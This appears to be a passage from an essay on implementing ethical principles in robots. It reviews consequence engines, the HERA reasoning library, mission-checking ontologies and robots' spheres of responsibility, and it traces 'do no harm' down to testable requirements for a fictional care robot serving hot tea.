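Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the approach further with a humanoid robot. According to Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the robot lost utility for breaking any of Asimov's laws and lost the most for breaking the first. Nallur calls this arrangement extremely fragile because a typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the single utility figure with explicit comparisons in a fixed order: the person's distance from danger, then obedience to orders, then the robot's own safety. If every task the robot's controller suggests would let the person get too close to danger, a planner proposes three places where the robot could intercept the person. A log, modelled on an aircraft's black box, records the robot's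 beliefs, the scores and the rule behind each choice.

In demonstrations with two NAO humanoids, one of which stood in for a human, the other robot avoided a dangerous object when it had no orders, walked up to it when ordered to, and delayed obeying an order when it had to block the "human" from reaching danger. Its behaviour also depended on its settings. When the researchers reduced the danger distance from 1.5 metres to 1 metre and set the robot to prefer interception points where it could wait longer, it let the "human" get much closer to the object before stopping it.

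Verification became difficult even at this scale. With two options to compare, the checker confirmed each of the three laws in less than a minute. With three, the researchers gave up after a week. They then added assumptions, for example that if one task is safer than a second and the second is safer than a third, the first is safer than the third. Each proof then took 64 to 76 hours. But in the rescue demonstrations the robot compared five options (two objects and three interception points), so the proofs don't cover a choice among all five.

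### "Do no harm" as a formula

A logical system can check an action against a principle without reducing everything to one score. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that does this. A designer draws a causal graph whose nodes are actions and consequences, writes an equation for how each consequence depends on the others, and gives each node a positive or negative utility. The program then tests each action against several ethical principles.

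HERA includes a do-no-harm principle. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, define a version for plans, which are sequences of actions. A plan is permissible if, for every fact p that is true when the plan ends:

Bad(p) → ¬Caused(p)

The symbol ¬ means "not". A fact is bad if its utility is below zero, and a plan causes it if the fact is true at the end and some action in the plan has it as an effect. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever kills one person and saves five. The formula forbids pulling the lever because the one death is an effect of that action, but it permits doing nothing because the five were already going to die when the plan began.

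The formula considers only the state at the end of a plan, so it can miss temporary harms that matter in a home. Suppose a robot shuts Leo in a cupboard while it mops the floor, then lets him out. "Leo is shut in" is no longer true when the plan ends, so the plan passes unless the designer has also listed a lasting effect, such as distress.

The formula can also be too strict. If the ontology records every puncture as a harm, no plan for giving a vaccination is permissible, and the planner returns nothing until the designer writes a separate permission.

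The planner also returns no plan when every plan that reaches the goal would harm someone. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) observes that "do no harm" gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable. Having no plan may be acceptable before the robot starts work, but it doesn't help a robot that is holding a patient in the air when the sling begins to tear. The designer therefore needs a second principle for choosing the lesser harm.

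HERA offers three others, which can conflict. In one example, a care robot tells Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but it makes him healthier.

- The utilitarian principle requires the action with the greatest total utility, so the robot must lie.
- The Pareto principle rules out an action only if another is better in some respect and worse in none, so the robot may lie or not.
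- The principle of double effect allows harm as a side effect but never as a means. It forbids the lie, because Mr Smith's false belief is what gets him to exercise.

The verdicts also depend on how the graph represents causation. In another HERA example, a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. HERA uses a "but for" test, and he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard doesn't count as causing his death, and even double effect permits it. The counterfactual account of harm has the same problem, called pre-emption. The formula from Krarup and colleagues would forbid the act, provided the designer had listed his death among the act's effects.

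More recent work combines this kind of reasoning with model checking. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a version of HERA rebuilt in the framework Dennis and colleagues had used. Its example applies double effect to a smart home that would not evacuate.

### Checking a mission before it starts

Some of the checking can happen before the robot moves. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, describe the Mission Execution Ontology, developed at the Naval Postgraduate School for military vehicles, including ones capable of lethal force. It represents a mission as a graph of goals, and each goal has three possible exits:

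| Exit | When the vehicle takes it | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | It has achieved the goal | Usually the next goal |
| Fail | It has failed in a way it can't recover from | Often to aborting the mission |
| Constraint | It recognises that continuing would break an ethical constraint | A different goal, such as consulting a commander |

The relation "canExecute" links the vehicle to goals it can complete, and "canIdentify" links it to constraints whose imminent violation it can recognise. A reasoner checks that the vehicle can complete its goals, that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint, and that some runs could succeed.

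The second relation would be useful in a harm ontology. Suppose the goal is to take the scissors to Anna, and the constraint is to keep pointed objects out of Leo's reach. If the robot's camera can't see anything below table height, the robot can't tell when a toddler is about to grab the scissors. The plan should fail the check before the robot picks up the scissors.

The proof is only as reliable as the entries people make, including the statement that a vehicle can identify a violation. The ontology also leaves out the conditions that mark success, failure or an imminent violation, so developers have to describe these separately in text and diagrams. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the vehicle can interpret its situation and that the mission plan has already settled any competing priorities.

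OWL, the ontology's language, causes further problems because it treats missing facts as unknown. If an axiom requires every mission to have a vehicle that can identify toddlers, and nobody has listed one, the reasoner may infer that an unnamed vehicle exists instead of reporting the gap. It may also conclude that two names refer to the same thing. As a remedy, the researchers are exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data are complete and well formed.

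### The sphere of responsibility

A robot that intervened in every danger it predicted would be hard to live with. The robot that Bremner and colleagues built assumes that people don't know which objects are dangerous, so in a kitchen it would stop a cook from reaching a hot stove. Designers therefore need to set a robot's sphere of responsibility, meaning the dangers it should act on, and Hutler and colleagues give cases that show what this depends on.

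The first is the robot's abilities. The eldercare robot that can't climb stairs can't prevent a fall on the second floor, but it may be able to call an ambulance. The same harm can therefore be outside the sphere for one action and inside it for another.

A robot's responsibilities can't depend only on its abilities, though. If they did, a manufacturer could reduce them by leaving out the microphone that would let the robot hear someone fall. It makes more sense to decide first what people may reasonably expect of an eldercare robot, and then give it the sensors to meet those expectations.

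Whether the robot should step in also depends on who is at risk. It may have to step in for a young child but not for a competent adult, because adults should be able to make their own decisions and answer for them. An engine that scores only physical danger can't distinguish these cases, so it also needs information about who is at risk and whether they understand the danger.

Hutler and colleagues use "responsibility" narrowly, to cover only the harms that count as caused by the robot. They don't suggest blaming the robot, and they doubt that holding one morally or legally responsible is practical. They look to personal injury law, including malpractice and product liability, for guidance on where to set the limits.

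### Doing and allowing, task by task

The systems above handle inaction differently, and none of their approaches would suit every robot. The 2014 consequence engine treats standing by as equivalent to causing the harm. HERA models inaction as never directly causing harm, though it may let harm happen. For Hutler and colleagues, the status of inaction depends on whether the robot has taken on the task.

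Suppose a robot puts a surgical sponge into an incision and closes the wound without removing it, and the patient gets an infection. The formula from Krarup and colleagues forbids this plan because it causes a bad fact, "sponge inside patient". Now suppose a nurse put the sponge in before the robot's plan began. The formula allows the robot to close the wound over it, even though the patient gets the same infection, because no action in the plan put the sponge there.

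A designer can fix this by listing "sponge sealed inside" as an effect of closing the wound, or by making a sponge count part of the task. Neither change would make sense for a robot that mops the operating theatre. The mopping robot also fails to remove the sponge, but nobody gave it that job. The designer therefore has to decide, for each task, which unfinished steps count as doing harm.

The same applies to the cellar hatch. If the robot opened it to fetch potatoes, leaving it open is part of the robot's action, and the robot should close or guard it. If Anna left it open, the robot's duty to act depends on whether it is responsible for looking after Leo.

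### When to hand the decision to a person

According to Hutler and colleagues, a robot that is responsible for a possible harm must either avoid it or call for human attention. Calling for a human is appropriate when the robot can detect the harm but isn't competent to judge it. They doubt that a robot should determine whether a patient's decision is fully autonomous, let alone challenge that decision. If a patient refuses medicine, a care robot could report the refusal to a nurse and leave any persuasion to the nurse.

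Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask when its ethical principles disagree, as they do about lying to Mr Smith. Disagreement is a good reason to ask, but an action isn't necessarily safe just because the principles agree on it. All three principles permit throwing the biggest person off the boat, so a robot that asked only when they disagreed wouldn't ask before doing it. A robot should also have to ask before certain serious or irreversible actions, whatever its principles permit. The Mission Execution Ontology can impose this kind of rule by requiring a vehicle to consult a commander before using lethal force.

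Asking a person takes time, and Nallur warns that adding people to the loop could slow down rescue and treatment after a large accident. A consequence engine that updates every half-second will often face choices that nobody could make in time. The self-driving car that steered Bob into the safety fence also had no time to ask. A robot can hand a decision to a person when it can wait safely, for instance by putting down the scissors before it asks. Otherwise, the designer has to decide in advance what the robot will do if no answer comes.

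The person also needs to understand the choice. Krarup and colleagues' program lets users ask why the robot chose one plan over another, then compares the two under the robot's principle. In their user study, these explanations helped people understand the principles behind a plan.

### What an ontology can supply

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe a software agent that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then picks the action that violates them least. It relies on outside sources to say which actions violate which principles. A harm graph could be one of those sources, since it can link "the scissors are pointing at Anna" to the risk of a puncture. The agent would still need several inputs that the graph can't provide:

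| Input | What an ontology can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Which people and hazards to simulate, and which outcomes count as harms | A simulator and a model of how people move |
| Probabilities | A place to store them | Data on accidents, behaviour and sensor errors |
| Priorities | The kinds of harm that need ranking, and who may suffer them | A decision by people about the ranking |
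| Boundary of responsibility | The robot's abilities and each person's vulnerabilities | A decision by people about what the robot is there to do |

Probabilities can change which action looks best. Suppose the engine predicts that Leo will run straight into the hatch, which scores 10 for harm, and that blocking him will cause a collision, which scores 4, so the robot blocks him. But if toddlers in his position stop or turn aside seven times out of ten, the expected score for not blocking him is 0.3 × 10, or 3, which looks better than 4. Many parents would still choose the bump over a 30% chance of a fall into a cellar, so the designer also has to decide how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes.

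HERA can also represent uncertainty about values. In one example, the robot starts with no information about whether it is good to kill three people or to bake them a cake. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a killing, its confidence that killing is permissible under the utilitarian principle falls from 50% to 20%. A robot with an ontology that lists death as a harm would not need to learn this from examples.

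Priorities are harder to write down, because a simple ranking is often too crude. Dennis and colleagues point out that their engine always puts people before the robot, so it can't let the robot avoid its own destruction by moving slightly too close to someone. An ontology that graded harms by severity could express such an exception, but people would still have to decide how close the robot may get.

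## One principle followed down to sensor requirements

Ruth lives in a care home and wants a hot cup of tea. She has a tremor and little feeling in her hands. A robot with an arm, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera fetches the tea from the kitchen. Ruth, the robot and its requirements are fictional, but the burn data and the regulations are real.

### From "do no harm" to a scald

The designers first have to choose a harm verb, and "scald" is the obvious one for hot tea. The harm-verb method then gives them five features to track: the temperature of the liquid, how long it touches the skin, the state of the skin, Ruth's grip, and the path a spill would take.

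Narrowing "do no harm" to "do not scald" already loses some of the principle's meaning. Ruth may also mind being handed lukewarm tea or drinking from a beaker that looks like a toddler's, which "do no harm" arguably covers and "do not scald" does not. A robot could also satisfy the narrower rule by never bringing her tea.

The verb "scald" also leaves a gap in the ontology because it covers only burns from liquid or steam. A hot mug can burn Ruth's fingers without spilling. Someone with normal feeling would put the mug down, but Ruth might hold it for minutes, so the designers need a second entry for burns from hot surfaces. They are more likely to notice this if they start by considering how well her hands can feel heat, rather than with the verb.

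### Choosing a temperature

CMS, the American agency that regulates nursing homes funded by Medicare and Medicaid, gives its inspectors a table of how long hot water takes to cause a third-degree burn, which destroys the full thickness of the skin:

| Water temperature | Time to a third-degree burn |
|---|---|
| 68°C | 1 second |
| 64°C | 2 seconds |
| 60°C | 5 seconds |
| 56°C | 15 seconds |
| 52°C | 1 minute |
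| 51°C | 3 minutes |
| 48°C | 5 minutes |

Sources disagree on these figures. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* cites experiments from 1947 in which water at 49°C took nine minutes to cause a second-degree burn. CMS lists only five minutes for a more severe burn at about the same temperature.

Spilled tea also cools as it spreads, unlike the water in a bath. Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, simulated a spill that just soaks a layer of cotton 1 mm thick, and calculated the damage to the skin underneath:

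Ω = ∫ P e^(−ΔE/RT) dt

Here T is the absolute temperature at the base of the epidermis (the outer layer of skin), t is time, R is the gas constant, and P and ΔE are constants fitted to burn experiments. A superficial burn corresponds to Ω = 0.53, and a burn that reaches the layer below corresponds to Ω = 1. Ω was 0.23 for tea at 80°C, 0.97 at 85°C and 4.27 at 90°C, so each extra five degrees multiplied the damage by more than four.

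An engineer who copies this formula into a robot should check the units. Log's text gives ΔE as 6.28 × 10⁸ joules per mole. *Review of the initial treatment and avoidance of scald injuries* (Bourdon, Nelson-Cheeseman and Abraham, 2017) lists the same number per kilomole, which must be right. With Log's units, the robot would calculate that no drink could burn anyone.

The sources disagree about what is safe. In Log's simulation, a small spill at 80°C doesn't cause even a superficial burn, but according to the CMS table, water at 68°C destroys the skin in one second. Bourdon and colleagues studied larger spills through a cotton shirt. They calculate that an uncovered 237 ml drink poured at 85°C needs only one minute of cooling before it no longer risks burning an adult halfway through the dermis, the layer under the epidermis. Yet *How would you like your tea, vicar?* found that tea could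 still cause a full-thickness burn after ten minutes of cooling. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how long the liquid stays on the skin.

The designers should assume that spilled tea will stay against Ruth's skin for a long time. If it runs over her hand, she may not feel it. If it lands in her lap, she will probably feel it but may not manage to pull the wet cloth away. In Log's simulation at 85°C, removing the cloth after 2.5 seconds halved the damage, while removing it after 5 seconds reduced it by only about 15%.

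Her age is another reason for caution. In *Age-associated changes in multimodal pain perception*, older adults first felt heat as painful at 45.7°C on average and younger adults at 43.0°C, though the two groups were about equally sensitive to pressure. *A framework of biomarkers for skin aging* links this loss of feeling to low-temperature burns, and *Scald Burns While Bathing Among Elderly People in Japan* describes such burns in baths filled at about 44°C. According to *Chronic Pain Following Physical and Emotional Trauma*, older adults also tend to burn faster, more severely and at lower temperatures.

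The designers can't work out from this how many degrees to subtract. In Log's model, thinning the epidermis from 80 to 40 micrometres more than doubled the damage. But *Dermatological ultrasound in assessing skin aging* reports that researchers still struggle to define how skin thickness changes with age, and that sun-exposed skin tends to get thicker after 60. The robot therefore can't calculate a safe temperature from Ruth's age.

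If the designers choose 56°C, there are 15 seconds before a third-degree burn, according to CMS, which is enough time for a carer in the room to pull the wet cloth away. It is also a drinkable temperature. In *A Review of Hot Beverage Temperatures*, Abraham and Diller, who have both served in scald litigation, recommend serving hot drinks at 54 to 71°C.

### What the robot can tell from outside the cup

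An ordinary camera can't distinguish hot tea from cold. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) illustrates this with two identical bottles of water, one at about 60°C and the other at about 20°C, which only a thermal camera can tell apart. But Ruth's robot has to distinguish 56°C from 60°C, and a thermal camera measures only the temperature of the cup's surface.

Once the cup has warmed up, heat passes through its wall as fast as it escapes into the air:

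k(T_tea − T_cup)/L = h(T_cup − T_air)

Solving for the temperature of the tea gives:

T_tea = T_cup + (hL/k)(T_cup − T_air)

T_cup is the temperature of the outside of the cup, L is the thickness of the wall and k is its thermal conductivity. The coefficient h describes how readily the surface loses heat to the air, and Log uses 10 watts per square metre per degree. Assume a room at 22°C and a thermal camera accurate to within 2°C, which is a round number chosen for the calculation, not a measured error. One cup is a ceramic mug with a 4 mm wall and a conductivity of 1.5 watts per metre per degree. The other is insulated with 5 mm of foam, which has a conductivity of 0.035.

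| | Ceramic mug | Foam cup | Robot doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the cup when the tea is at 56°C | 55.1°C | 36.0°C | Either |
| Highest reading the robot can accept | 53.1°C | 34.0°C | 34.0°C |
| Possible temperature of the tea at that reading | 51.9 to 56°C | 46.3 to 56°C | 32.3 to 56°C |

The robot can meet the limit with a ceramic mug if it recognises the mug as ceramic. It can also meet the limit with a foam cup, but Ruth may get tea at 46°C. If it doesn't know the type of cup, it has to assume foam, and any tea it then brings in a ceramic mug will be close to body temperature.

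These results are optimistic. If a draught doubles h, the outside of a foam cup holding tea at 56°C falls to 30.8°C, and the robot will estimate the tea at 43°C. Heat also takes roughly 20 seconds to cross the ceramic wall, so a freshly filled mug looks cool. Polished steel is worse because it emits little heat radiation. If a steel surface at 56°C emits a fifth of the maximum, the camera would measure it at about 30°C.

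The choice of cup also creates a conflict. The robot's camera can measure the heat of the ceramic mug, but at 55°C the mug could burn Ruth's fingers. The foam cup's insulation protects her fingers but also hides the heat from the camera.

Research on thermal cameras for robots hasn't yet shown whether they are accurate enough for this job. *HEARTH* (2026), a set of images for training robots, includes cups of hot water, but it records the "apparent temperature" of their surfaces. In *ThermoAct* (2026), a robot with a thermal camera handed over a cup of warm water, but the cup was only 28 to 32°C, too cool to scald anyone.

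The simplest remedy is to put a temperature probe in the tea and stir before the robot sets off. The kitchen's tea dispenser could measure the temperature instead of the robot. Waiting a fixed time is less reliable. According to Bourdon and colleagues, an uncovered 237 ml drink poured at 85°C cools to 59.5°C in ten minutes and 52.6°C in fifteen. With a lid, it takes about 25 minutes to reach 56°C, so the kitchen should let the tea cool before fitting one. Their tables for this cup size appear to contain an error, because they list the same temperatures for drinks poured at 75 and 80°C.

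### The requirements

The designers can now write requirements that someone can test:

| No. | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot shall bring Ruth a hot drink only if a probe in the stirred liquid has read 54°C or less and nobody has added liquid since | Compare the probe with a reference thermometer, then offer the robot drinks above and below the limit |
| 2 | The outside of the cup shall not exceed 43°C where she holds it | Attach a contact thermometer to a full cup |
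| 3 | The cup shall have two handles and a lid, and shall leak no more than 10 ml in five seconds when it tips over | Tip it over and collect the liquid |
| 4 | The robot shall put the cup on a table, at least 10 cm from the edge, and shall not carry it over her body | Record the path of the arm and the position of the cup |
| 5 | If the robot detects warm liquid on her clothes, it shall alert a carer within one second | Pour warm water on a clothed dummy |
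| 6 | If she asks for hotter tea, the robot shall pass the request to a carer | Ask it, in several different ways |
| 7 | If the probe reading or her care record is missing, the robot shall not deliver the drink and shall tell a carer | Disconnect each source in turn |

The first limit is 54°C to allow for a 2°C error in the probe. The second is the temperature at which Log starts counting damage. The 10 ml and 10 cm are guesses that the designers would have to check by experiment.

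Requirement 4 has the robot use a table because a force sensor in its wrist can detect Ruth taking the weight of the cup, but not whether she will still be holding it steadily a moment later. This is less sociable than handing her the cup of tea.

Requirement 5 can't make up for tea that is too hot, because a carer is unlikely to arrive in the few seconds when most of the damage occurs. Too many alerts would also do harm. CMS warns that frequent false alarms from devices that detect residents getting up can lead staff to stop responding, and reports that some homes had fewer falls after replacing the alarms with regular checks and other measures.

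### What an operational definition leaves out

Greenberg and Marble compare this kind of translation to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding detail. Engineers who adopt a concept from human relationships usually reduce it to an operational definition, meaning one they can build and measure. This often works well, but when the concept concerns how people treat each other, the reduction tends to discard the part that mattered. They add that the reduced definition can then replace the original, so people forget the word ever meant more. In the example of Ruth's tea, this could happen if care home staff came to believe that a robot that passes seven tests "does no harm".

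Their main example of a lost concept is vulnerability, and Ruth's case shows what can be lost when a risk figure replaces it. Suppose she spills one cup in 50, and a spill would cause a burn of severity 2 on some scale. Harold has steady hands but no feeling in his legs. He spills one cup in 100, but his burns would be twice as severe because he wouldn't notice them. Both have an expected harm of 0.04 per cup, but Ruth most needs a cup that doesn't spill, while Harold most needs cooler tea and someone to check his legs.

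An engineer could answer that a good risk model would keep tremor and numbness as separate variables, and that the mistake was reporting only the final number. That is fair for this example, and it amounts to giving vulnerability its own entry, as a harm ontology does. CMS already tells inspectors to think this way. It counts something as a hazard only if a vulnerable resident can get to it, and it lists thin skin, nerve damage, slow reactions and dementia among the conditions that make scalds more likely.

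But Greenberg and Marble also include the personal consequences for someone who relied on a machine that failed, and they count worry and disappointment as harms in themselves. Extra variables would not capture these harms. After one scald, Ruth may be afraid of the robot and stop asking for tea. The home could count her requests, but a drop might be due to fear, illness or hot weather.

The engineer's strongest reply is that only an operational definition can be tested. An inspector can check 54°C with a thermometer but can't check whether a robot "respects Ruth's vulnerability", which a manufacturer could claim of any machine. Greenberg and Marble accept much of this, since they want definitions that engineers can measure "accurately, reliably, and repeatably" without losing the richness of the original concept. The engineer is right about testing, but a test can't reveal what its definition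 omits. A robot could pass the first requirement with every cup and still burn Ruth's fingers on a ceramic mug. The designers therefore need to record what each requirement leaves out, and carers should check real incidents against that record.

### Who may settle the temperature

Ruth may want her tea hotter than 56°C. In the studies that Abraham and Diller review, the average preferred temperature for coffee ranged from about 60 to 71°C. They found no such studies of tea, so preferences for tea have to be estimated from those for coffee. *Calculating the optimum temperature for serving hot beverages* (2008) weighs enjoyment against the danger of burns and, according to Abraham and Diller, puts the optimum at 57.8°C. That optimum depends on how much weight burns are given, and Ruth may give them less weight than her daughter does.

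Federal rules protect both safety and choice without resolving the conflict between them. CMS requires nursing homes to serve food and drink at a "safe and appetizing temperature", but doesn't specify one in degrees. It also protects residents' right to make their own dietary choices. A home can't settle the matter by asking Ruth to sign a waiver, because under CMS guidance her consent doesn't relieve the home of its duty to prevent avoidable accidents. Staff should instead find out why she wants something risky and look for a way to honour the choice. For example, they and Ruth might agree on tea at 62°C in a lidded cup while a carer sits with her.

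The manufacturer is poorly placed to decide because it doesn't know Ruth. The home knows her, but it has a reason to serve everyone lukewarm tea. LeadingAge Ohio's *Survey Tip of the Week* (2026) warns care providers that a burn from a hot drink can lead to an "immediate jeopardy" citation, the most serious level. If the robot arrives with a factory limit that nobody may change, that limit becomes the home's policy without debate.

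Hutler and colleagues leave such trade-offs to democratic institutions, and compare the trade-offs to public health policy rather than to the moral decisions individuals make in daily life. They think several policies could be acceptable, and they suggest starting with research into what a cross-section of the people affected need and value. For Ruth's tea, that research should include residents as well as managers and relatives. A robot needs a medical record of Ruth's numbness to protect her, so the public also has to decide whether it may hold one.

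Regulators have faced a similar choice over showers. According to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Hot Water Temperatures*, a draft of federal inspection guidance specified 100°F (38°C), but the final version, in force since April 2025, dropped the figure. Missouri homes may follow residents' preferences within the state's range of 105 to 120°F (41 to 49°C), as long as the water is safe. That seems a reasonable model for tea, with public rules setting the outer limits and the resident and staff choosing within them. The limits would differ between countries. HSE's *Scalding and burning* explains that in England the Care Quality Commission is the relevant body for patient safety in the homes it registers, so a robot sold in both places would need different settings.

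### Where the translation failed

| Kind of failure | What Ruth's robot loses | Why | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague concept | Disappointment and indignity, once "do no harm" becomes "do not scald" | The principle doesn't specify which harms to measure | List the excluded harms and make a named person responsible for them |
| Missing entry | Burns from the cup itself | "Scald" covers only liquid and steam | Search from each person's vulnerabilities as well as from verbs |
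| Feature no sensor reports | The temperature of the tea, and the numbness in her hands | The thermal camera measures only surfaces, and numbness isn't visible | Put a probe in the stirred tea, and consult her care record |
| Threshold without an agreed value | The disagreement behind the figure of 56°C | Studies assume different spills, contact times and depths of burn | Publish the assumptions with the limit, and collect data on older skin |
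| Clash with the resident's wish | Tea as hot as she likes it | Tea at the temperatures many people prefer can burn within seconds | Use a cup that resists spills, and agree a higher limit when a carer is present |
| Unclear authority | Her say, and the public's, over the limit | The federal rule gives no figure, so a factory setting can fill the gap | Set outer limits publicly, and let residents and staff choose within them |

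Better sensors would fix only part of the third failure. The fourth needs medical research, and the last two need decisions by people with the authority to make them.

### Evidence from working robots

Neither Hutler and colleagues nor Greenberg and Marble report testing the harm ontology on a robot, so neither paper provides evidence that it reduces the harm a robot does to people.

Ruth's care home could test this. The same robot would deliver drinks with and without the ontology, in random order, while a carer checked each cup before a resident touched it. The carer would record unsafe deliveries, such as tea above the limit or a cup too near the edge, along with refusals and complaints about cold tea. The test should include some drinks and containers the designers never listed, such as soup in a paper bowl. If the ontology cut unsafe deliveries from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about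 2,300 deliveries under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty residents drinking three cups a day would provide the total of 4,600 in less than six weeks.
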